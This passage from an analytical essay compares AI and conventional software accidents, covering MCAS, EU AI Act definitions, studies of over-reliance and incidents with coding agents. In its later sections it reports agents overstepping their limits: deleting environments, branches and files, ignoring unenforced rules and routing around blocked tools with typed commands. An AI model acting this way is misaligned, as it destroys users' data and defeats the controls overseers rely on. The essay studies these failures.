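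Much of Maas's evidence comes from systems that did not learn from data. He cites false alarms in US nuclear forces and the semi-autonomous Patriot air defences that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. He also writes that AI has already shown a risk of flash crashes, but one of his two sources is the timeline by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, which wrongly counted the 2010 crash as an AI failure. These cases show that fast, opaque automation can be dangerous, but they do not isolate the effect of learning. Maas makes an exception for AI whose decisions take effect slowly. Courts may use a biased algorithm in sentencing, for example, but human organisations have to carry out the sentences, which gives people some time to notice errors. An algorithm can be equally opaque in a court and in a market, so the difference in how quickly harm spreads comes from where it is used.

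The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how institutions can multiply the harm from a wrong output. Dobbe describes how the authorities used a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families ran up heavy debts and had to sell their homes or vehicles. However the risk scores were calculated, the harm came from what officials did to the families they suspected. Dobbe argues that proper legal protection for people who disputed the decision would have been one safeguard.

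Using a learned program can also change the system around it. Older machine translation programs worked in several steps, and Bianchi and colleagues note that engineers could check the result of each step before an error reached the next. Newer systems use a single neural network for the whole job, which removes those checks. Replacing the network with an older program would restore them, so assuming that nothing else had changed would be misleading. Engineers can still check the final output. If a language model were connected to a car's brakes and steering, Bianchi and colleagues would have the driver confirm each operation on a screen. That check would work equally well with a hand-written program, although it would catch errors later than a check between steps and would be too slow for emergency braking.

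### The Boeing 737 MAX

Simple, hand-written software played a central part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with a flight-control function called MCAS. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down.

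One MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half of its remaining range in that direction. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS would act again after five seconds if the sensor reading was still too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, until the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off, and 157 people died. The usual total of 346 deaths therefore reflects both how severe each accident was and that the failure happened twice.

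Leveson's column gives the example of a program that wrongly treats an aircraft as stalling and endangers it by issuing a command to escape the stall. This is close to what happened in both crashes. In each, the program followed its rule, but the rule relied on one sensor and let the program repeat a dangerous command.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, then flew on by hand and landed safely. Because the program and the fault were the same on both flights, the different outcomes show how much severity can depend on what surrounds a program.

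Anyone at Boeing with access to MCAS's rule could have read it, but the company left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Poor understanding can therefore contribute to an accident even when the software is simple. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to push the nose down harder than pilots could pull it up. The last two changes would limit a neural network in MCAS's place just as well.

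If a neural network had sent the same commands to the stabiliser, the same people would have died. The crashes show that software can cause a severe accident without learning or even being complicated, but they don't show whether a learned controller would have been worse. A network trained on both sensors might have learned to ignore the faulty one, or it might have pushed the nose down on flights where both were working.

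### What the replacement test leaves out

The replacement test is whether a hand-written program in the same position would have caused the same loss. The argument about consequences usually adds the condition that the hand-written program sends the same wrong output. If the output, position and surroundings are all the same, the loss must be the same too. This follows from how the comparison is set up, so it is not evidence about AI.

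Two things could still make AI accidents more severe on average. Learned systems might make larger errors, or people might put them in positions where the same error costs more. Both appear in a formula for average severity:

average severity = sum over all errors of (share of accidents with that error × loss from that error in that position)

Suppose a conventional program and a learned program each control a $100 million account, and every accident costs either $1 million or $50 million. If 10% of the conventional program's accidents are large, its average loss per accident is $5.9 million. If 20% of the learned program's accidents are large, its average loss is $10.8 million, so its accidents are almost twice as severe on average. The learned program still passes the replacement test every time, because any given error costs the same whichever program makes it. If its owner then gave it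 a $200 million account and each loss doubled, its average loss would rise to $21.6 million.

The argument therefore also has to assume that learned and hand-written programs make errors of similar size and are used in similar roles. Leveson, Marcus and Cerf do not supply this assumption, because their point was that ordinary software can be dangerous. Testing that assumption requires evidence about how AI behaves and how people use it.

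Williams and Yampolskiy's own framework allows for the possibility that AI makes accidents more severe. They rate a system's potential damage partly by the energy it contains and partly by its "knowledge gap", the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. A wide gap raises the rating from medium to high for a medium-energy system, such as transport, and from high to catastrophic for a high-energy system, such as a nuclear plant. A moderate gap changes neither rating. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, adapted from earlier work on industrial accidents, rather than measurements of AI accidents.

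The advice to limit exposure still holds despite this criticism. Suppose both programs in the example have $100 million accounts again, but a safeguard stops any loss at $10 million. The conventional program's average loss falls from $5.9 million to $1.9 million, and the learned program's falls from $10.8 million to $2.8 million. The gap shrinks from $4.9 million to $0.9 million. The limit helps more with the learned program because that program makes more of the large errors. The program would have to be unable to change or avoid the safeguard. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend conventional safeguards and human oversight wherever an AI could do great damage.

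### The definition of AI in European law

If harm depends on what a program controls, lawmakers have a reason to regulate programs by their possible consequences rather than by the technology inside them. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, made this case while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The Act imposes its main duties, such as documentation and human oversight, on AI in high-risk uses like hiring and medical devices. If the law defined AI narrowly, those duties would not apply to a conventional program that could make the same decisions.

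In a March 2022 essay for Wired, summarised on the Hertie School's website, Bryson opposed limiting the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning. She argued for a broad definition in an interview with Derivry (2022), where she said she would answer "yes, but not very" if asked whether a thermostat is intelligent. In her view, this definition would do thermostat makers little harm, because most thermostats are not high-risk and nobody is likely to mistake one for a person. But if a system could do some damage, its maker should be able to show that they built it with care, as with any other product.

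Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament’s AI Regulation*, want the same care taken whether a life-changing decision comes from a large language model, a spreadsheet macro or "steam-punk clockwork". They are also concerned that if the law places heavy duties on AI alone, companies will have a reason to pretend that their systems are not intelligent.

On the opposing side, Barczentewic (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the definition in the Commission's original proposal would bring a broad range of software under regulation and impose significant costs on the European economy. Haataja and Bryson had some sympathy with complaints about unnecessary burdens. They opposed requiring employers to review the effect on fundamental rights only when their hiring software counted as AI, because hiring changes people's lives whether or not AI is involved.

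The final definition is narrower than Bryson wanted. Under the text quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, an AI system operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Commission's guidelines exclude basic data processing, simple predictions based on averages and some long-established optimisation methods, as well as the rule-based systems that Recital 12 excludes.

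Under this definition, the fund company's 9% rule, Knight's router and MCAS would probably not count as AI, though financial regulators and aviation authorities have their own rules for such systems. Trading programs are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if they did count as AI. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, suggests that the uncertain boundary may matter little in practice, because the software behind the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) called the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

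In the interview, Bryson allowed that AI differs from other products in some ways, such as that a process can go ahead without anyone there to second-guess it. This is an important difference from a paper form or a hand tool, but not from most conventional software. For example, nobody approved each of the millions of orders that Knight's router sent.

### Rules for autonomous agents

Financial regulators have generally relied on technology-agnostic rules, which apply the same way whatever technology a firm uses. The US market access rule, for instance, requires brokers to block an oversized order whether it comes from a person, a hand-written program or a neural network. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators "must keep asking" whether such rules remain sufficient as AI becomes more capable, because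 they had not designed their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to supervise everything an agent does.

An agent that shops for a customer might need different rules from conventional software. When a conventional program pays a £10 subscription on the first of each month, the customer knows in advance what it will do. Someone who asks an agent to "refresh my wardrobe", one of Breeden's examples, approves a goal without knowing which payments the agent will make. Breeden asks how customers should consent to a series of purchases, and who should be liable if one is mistaken or fraudulent. A £200 spending limit would cap the customer's loss but wouldn't answer either question.

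She said firms in financial markets were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She wanted regulators to consider both whether each firm could use its own models well and whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the behaviour of many agents. She was concerned that agents might respond to the same events in similar ways, a possibility that experiments with AI traders have begun to test.

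Breeden was raising a question about future rules and did not present evidence that AI accidents had been more severe than others. She suggested exploring safeguards, including a mechanism like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a mechanism could also stop conventional programs.

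## Whether poor understanding makes mistaken use of AI more likely

Well-meaning people sometimes give a program a job it cannot do. Those who worry about AI accidents expect this to happen more often with learned systems. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People understand learned systems less well than conventional software.
2. People who misunderstand a tool trust it with the wrong tasks.
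3. Mistaken use is therefore more likely with learned systems.

The conclusion is only about likelihood and leaves open how large each loss would be.

Understanding a program can mean being able to explain why it produced a particular output, as an engineer might, or knowing which jobs it does well and when to check its work, as a user might. Most drivers cannot explain how their brakes work, but they can drive safely because they know roughly how far the car will travel before it stops. Ignorance of how a system works therefore leads to mistaken use only if it also leaves people too optimistic about what the system can do, because someone who distrusts an unfamiliar tool will probably leave it alone.

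### Why learned systems are harder to understand

Conventional programs often start from a specification, a description of what the program should do with each kind of input. If a payroll program has to deduct 20% of income above a threshold, a tester can work out the correct payslip by hand and compare it with the program's output. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers train a network on examples instead. The network may do exactly what its training rewarded and still be dangerous. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines unintentional failures as those in which a system's output is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

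Investigators could trace Knight's loss to its forgotten code, but they couldn't trace an error by a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to a particular line. The model's behaviour comes from more training data than anyone could check. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training such models, contains roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Even reading it all might not explain an error, because errors usually come from the combined effect of many documents rather than from one bad page.

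Small changes in input can also cause large changes in output, in both AI and conventional software. A conventional rule to sell a share below $95 does nothing at $95.01 and sells at $94.99, but anyone who reads the rule knows where the change occurs. No document shows where a neural network's answers change. Siva Kumar and colleagues list failures that occur when someone tilts an image, zooms in or adds noise, and a language model may answer differently if a question loses its question mark.

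This makes it harder for users to predict from experience what a system will do. Someone who has watched a calculator multiply 50 pairs of numbers correctly can reasonably trust it with the next pair, but a language model that has summarised 50 contracts correctly may still misread the next one because of an unusual clause. Arnold and Toner warn that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in settings that differ, even subtly, from those in their training data.

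Repairs to AI systems are also less certain. A programmer who finds a 50 where there should be a 5 can correct it, and that mistake will not return unless someone puts it back, though the correction may break something else. Engineers usually repair a learned system by training it further, which adjusts many of its numbers at once. They can show that the unwanted behaviour has stopped on the inputs they test, but it may return when a user phrases a request in a way they did not think of.

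Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, has narrowed this gap a little. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school, so tracing revealed a process that asking the model did not. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work.

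### What testing can establish

A common reply is that people often do not understand conventional software either. Large programs run to millions of lines, which someone could read but perhaps no one has. Companies therefore rely heavily on testing, which cannot show that the most dangerous systems fail as rarely as they need to.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such testing would take. Software that controls an aircraft might need to fail no more than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none during a test is:

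chance of no failures = e^(−failure rate × hours of testing)

If a program fails once per billion hours on average and is tested for a billion hours, the exponent is −1. This program only just meets the target, and its chance of getting through the test without failing is e^(−1), or about 37%. A program that fails twice as often misses the target but still has a 14% chance. To be 95% confident that a program meets the target, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

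A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Testers could run 10,000 copies at once and finish in about 11 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. A shorter test reveals little, because a program that fails 100 times as often as the target allows would still have about a 90% chance of running for a million hours, or 114 years, without failing.

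Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that Butler and Finelli wanted, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

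The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them give. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

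One exception is a system that handles one input a day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Little more than a year of testing could show that such a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. In general, the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", according to Littlewood in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

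All this weakens Arnold and Toner's contrast between older automated systems and modern AI. They write that engineers validate many older systems through exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis, whereas modern AI has too many possibilities to test. Large conventional programs also have too many. The contrast is stronger for mathematical analysis. Engineers can sometimes prove from the code that a conventional program will never send a certain command. With a large network, they have to rely mostly on samples of its behaviour, which, as Arnold and Toner point out, may show that it is acceptable on average but reveal little about extreme cases.

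These limits matter most for very rare failures. A company can measure common errors quite easily. If a chatbot misreads 20 of 1,000 test invoices, its error rate is about 2%, give or take one percentage point, as long as later invoices resemble the ones in the test. Many people use AI without such a test, so the likelihood of mistaken use depends on how accurate their impressions of it are.

### Treating AI failures as ordinary software failures

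What people know about conventional software may give them some wrong impressions of AI. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard listed ways machine learning can fail, and tried the list out with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. They often saw software developers and lawyers interpret these failures as traditional software attacks, such as data theft.

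That interpretation can lead people to take the wrong precautions. Seven of the 11 kinds of deliberate attack on the list require no unauthorised access. For example, an attacker can get a wrong result by submitting a slightly altered X-ray image through the same channel as any other user, which stronger passwords would not prevent. Thinking of failures as break-ins or coding errors could also leave a team unprepared for accidents. The team may never check, for instance, whether an image classifier still works when someone knocks the camera out of position.

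This is weak evidence for the second premise. The researchers did not report how many people made the mistake, and they had no control group. They also observed people discussing failures, rather than deciding which tasks to give a system. The confusion may be fairly easy to correct. Microsoft used the list to change how its engineers develop machine learning systems, and each team now has to consider these threats before releasing a system.

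### Trusting wrong answers

Most experiments on the second premise measure over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

People find it hard to tell when a language model is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answers, most of which came with an explanation. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers then compared these estimates with the probabilities, not normally shown to users, that the models had assigned to their answers.

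Participants who read the models' usual explanations had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they could not tell the two apart. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

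The participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the two models in that part of the study answered only about half of their questions correctly. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally have expected better. The study's models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also much less capable than those of 2026. People judged a model's answers more accurately when its explanations were reworded to admit uncertainty in line with the model's own probabilities. At least part of the problem therefore comes from how a system presents its answers, which developers could change without making its inner workings any easier to understand.

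*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from a model's mistakes. In each, people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the AI assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation showed how much this track record affected people's trust.

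When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that track record had made no difference in that case. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

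The questions were hard. In the researchers' trial run, 90 students got 47% right, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two options. An accountant checking a chatbot's tax advice would have more knowledge to draw on. But people often consult AI on subjects they know little about, and many never find out whether the advice was right.

In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice also made people less willing to say that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to earn more for accurate answers. In one of these experiments, 310 people answered six questions and could decline to answer any of them, and some could also consult an AI model. Outside an experiment, someone who admits not knowing may ask a colleague or leave the task to an expert, so this effect could remove a useful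 safeguard.

Training does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model.

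Physicians given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The researchers had planted errors in only three of the six cases. If the other three were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The physicians were free to ignore the model and had been trained in AI, yet many apparently missed the errors or trusted the suggestions over their own judgement. A good model would make errors less often than this, so the trial measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often they receive one.

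Less experienced people may have even more trouble. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were least accurate, but that they did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence. The people who have the most to gain from a tool may therefore be bad at noticing its mistakes.

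### Misjudging AI's effect on one's own work

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

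Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic than the programmers, predicting a cut of nearly 40%.

The true increase in time could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44% of them had used the trial's main AI tool before. Still, the result shows that people can use a tool for dozens of hours and misjudge it. In this trial the mistake wasted time rather than causing accidents, partly because other programmers normally reviewed the work before accepting it.

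METR's later results suggest that AI has become more useful to programmers. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Since AI probably helps most on these tasks, METR thought the true gains were likely larger.

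If so, programmers who believe AI makes them faster may now be right, though they may still exaggerate by how much. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine published work from only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

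METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or too cautious. Their work may also suit AI less well.

### Distrust, experience and better models

People who misunderstand a tool sometimes trust it too little, rather than too much as the second premise assumes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecasting model more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In that situation, poor understanding makes people less likely to use a program, even for tasks that suit it. They may miss the benefits of a good tool, but their misunderstanding does not lead them to give it too much power.

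Other studies have found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation, and Jones and colleagues found strong trust in chatbots. In their fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, even though they received feedback. The human advisers were fellow participants, and people might have trusted an expert such as a doctor or engineer more. Even so, the result suggests that distrust may not protect people much from a fluent chatbot.

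Experience protects people better when errors are visible. Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and some jobs provide plenty of it. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines records of work at 718 companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. After AI agents arrived, colleagues took longer to review new code, made more comments and asked for revisions more often. This suggests the code needed more correction, but also that reviewers were not simply approving whatever the agents produced.

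Feedback is much less useful for rare failures. An AI trading program might make a small profit every day for three years and then lose everything on a day unlike any before it. Its owner would have seen about 750 trading days of good results and had no warning. A hand-written program could fail in the same way, but its owner could at least read its rules and consider what they would do in a market crash.

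Better models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the number that people accept. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports one sign of progress from a pilot experiment, in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the company's Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This does not show whether users had become better at judging the models. People still need to check the newest models' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

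A possible drawback is that people check less carefully when errors are rare. Arnold and Toner argue that operators come to trust a system that seems reliable, stop monitoring it closely, and rely on it in situations it wasn't designed for. But less checking does not necessarily cancel out the improvement. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half the errors, the user accepts errors in 5% of cases. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time, the user accepts errors in at most 2% of cases, even without checking anything. The better model is therefore safer for the same task. The danger is that people who see it succeed will use it for harder tasks, where it is wrong more often, or give it more power, which could affect the size of the losses.

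### Comparisons with conventional software

None of these studies directly tests whether mistaken use is more likely with AI than with conventional software. Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, and the trial with physicians compared flawed AI advice with sound AI advice. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with a model's. METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it, but did not measure whether people misjudge other new tools just as badly. Siva Kumar and colleagues come closest, because they saw people apply ideas about conventional software to AI, but they did not count how often people misunderstood either.

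People also place too much trust in conventional automation. Arnold and Toner write that researchers have documented the pattern "again and again", and some of their evidence has little to do with machine learning. For example, they cite a study of complacency in the 2010 Enbridge oil pipeline spill in Michigan, which involved conventional control-room software. This evidence supports the second premise for tools in general, but it does not show that learned systems are worse.

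A direct test would give two groups the same job, such as checking invoices for fraud. One group would use a hand-written program and the other a learned program that made the same number of errors. Researchers could count how many errors each group accepted and see which other jobs people would give each program. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of fluent language, they would also need to vary whether each program explained its answers.

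Without such a test, the best reason to expect a difference is that some learned systems accept almost any task. Nobody can mistakenly use a payroll program to find the right dose of a medicine, because it has no field for the question, but a chatbot will usually give a plausible answer. Arnold and Toner warn that a simple question-and-answer format can make an error-prone system look easy to use. Chatbot users therefore have far more opportunities to make this kind of mistake, and the experiments suggest that many users will not notice when they have chosen an unsuitable task. Mistaken use is probably more likely with chatbots and general-purpose agents than with most conventional programs, though nobody has measured by how much. The case is weaker for narrow learned systems, such as a network that only predicts share prices, because, like a payroll program, they can do only one job.

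## Whether poor understanding also makes the resulting losses larger

Poor understanding would make AI accidents more severe, not just more frequent, if it increased exposure, duration or amplification, or made the damage harder to reverse. People who cannot tell which permissions a system needs may grant too many, and may not foresee how the system will use them. When it fails, they may take longer to find and stop the fault, or have more trouble undoing the damage. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because their users often report failures in public.

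### Wider permissions than the task needs

Someone who installs a conventional backup program can usually find out which folders it reads and where it writes. An agent told to fix a broken program might need almost anything on the computer, so its user has to approve its actions one at a time or grant broad access in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes how frequent requests for approval wear users down until they approve everything or switch the requests off. The paper collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the reports described actual or demonstrated harm, 42% of it reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or passwords. About a quarter of these cases were demonstrations of possible attacks, so the figure covers more than accidents.

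Broad permissions played a part in an accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending, and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro planned to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the changes didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

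Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Amazon was in effect applying the replacement test, and it is right that a script with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But someone would have had to write or run the command to delete it, whereas Kiro, by the newspaper's account, came up with that step itself. The agent's choice therefore caused the damage, within limits set by its permissions. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which limits the possible damage from AI and conventional software alike.

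Users can also rely on limits that do not work as they expect. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 cases in which a coding agent departed from what its user expected. One developer wrote rules forbidding Google's Gemini CLI agent from running dangerous commands, such as deleting a branch (a separate line of work on a software project). The tool listed 14 rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice because the software did not enforce them. Controls failed outright like this in only three of the cases. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. Yan picked cases with unusually full records, so these proportions do not describe agents in general.

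Conventional programs often have excess permissions too, but these are usually less dangerous because a program can only carry out instructions that someone wrote. A hand-written program that reads a sales database and emails a weekly chart will not delete the database, even if its account allows it to, unless its code contains a delete command. An agent with the same account might use any of its permissions.

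### Average losses and dangerous positions

People may also put AI in more dangerous positions, which would raise the average loss even if AI made no position more dangerous. Suppose that 10% of conventional programs hold positions in which a failure could cost $100 million, and that the rest could each lose $1 million. The average possible loss is:

0.10 × $100 million + 0.90 × $1 million = $10.9 million

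If people trust AI with the dangerous position 30% of the time, the average becomes:

0.30 × $100 million + 0.70 × $1 million = $30.7 million

If all the programs failed equally often, a comparison of average losses would show AI accidents to be nearly three times as severe.

Whether the higher average counts against AI depends on why people gave it those positions. If they trusted it too much, as the experiments on over-reliance suggest they might have, then poor understanding did make the average accident more severe. But they may have chosen AI because it was better at the job. If it failed a third as often as the conventional programs, its expected harm would be slightly lower than theirs, despite the larger average loss.

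An insurer that covers every program a company runs should care about the average loss, but an engineer choosing a program for one position should compare the losses in that position. Nobody has measured how often people put AI in the dangerous positions, and they could do so less often than with conventional software. Breeden said that financial firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work. If only 5% of AI systems were in the $100 million position, their average possible loss would be $5.95 million, and AI accidents would look milder than conventional ones.

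### Actions that nobody listed in advance

An agent writes its own commands, so nobody can list them all before it starts. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent asked to renumber pages also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that deleted files its user had asked it to archive. Another tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" normally stands for the home folder in a command.

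An agent that lacks permission for a step may try to finish the job another way, whereas a conventional program normally stops or reports an error. In 77 of the 290 reports, restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools but not the commands it could type. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it with a typed command. Such a restriction may not reduce exposure at all, even though the user believes it does.

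Most unrequested actions are probably less harmful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions and finds that the agent went beyond the developer's request in about 10% of the episodes where the two were at odds. Agents typically added code that nobody wanted, or took a question as permission to make changes. Undoing extra code takes time, but it rarely involves lost data. But *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which covers 547 confirmed failures, finds that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than adversarial misuse.

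Conventional programs sometimes destroy things that nobody meant them to touch. In 2015 a Linux user reported that a script in Steam, a program for buying and playing games, had deleted all their files, including those on a backup drive. The script was supposed to empty Steam's folder. When it could not find the folder, it left the name blank, so the command applied to the whole system. A programmer had marked the line with the comment "Scary!", which was visible to anyone who read the script.

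In a very similar AI accident, reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly wiped out a developer's work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the way the agent handled junctions, which look like folders but point to other folders elsewhere. A program that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete files in the wrong place. A hand-written clean-up script with the same flaw would have deleted the same files.

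An agent can take a wider range of actions, so a larger share of its errors are probably serious, which would raise average severity. Permissions still limit the loss if something outside the agent enforces them. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, whatever it plans.

### Finding and stopping the fault

Some agent accidents end before anyone can intervene. Deleting 48,000 files in 103 seconds means deleting about 466 per second. In April 2026, the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Even if its founder had understood the agent perfectly, he could not have stopped it in nine seconds, though he might have given it less access.

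Understanding matters more in slower failures. None of the people in Yan's 30 cases reported noticing a problem before the agent acted, and in 16 cases they noticed only after it had done damage. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they noticed it. These findings are compatible, because someone can notice a deletion at once and still be too late to prevent it. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Yan also found that interrupting an agent often prevented its next step but left the user unsure which files were intact.

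The closest thing to a systematic comparison with other software comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve on average (1.12 units of time against 0.65, as company policy prevented the researchers from publishing the actual times). If losses built up steadily until an incident was resolved and nothing else differed, the average AI incident would have caused about 1.7 times as much loss.

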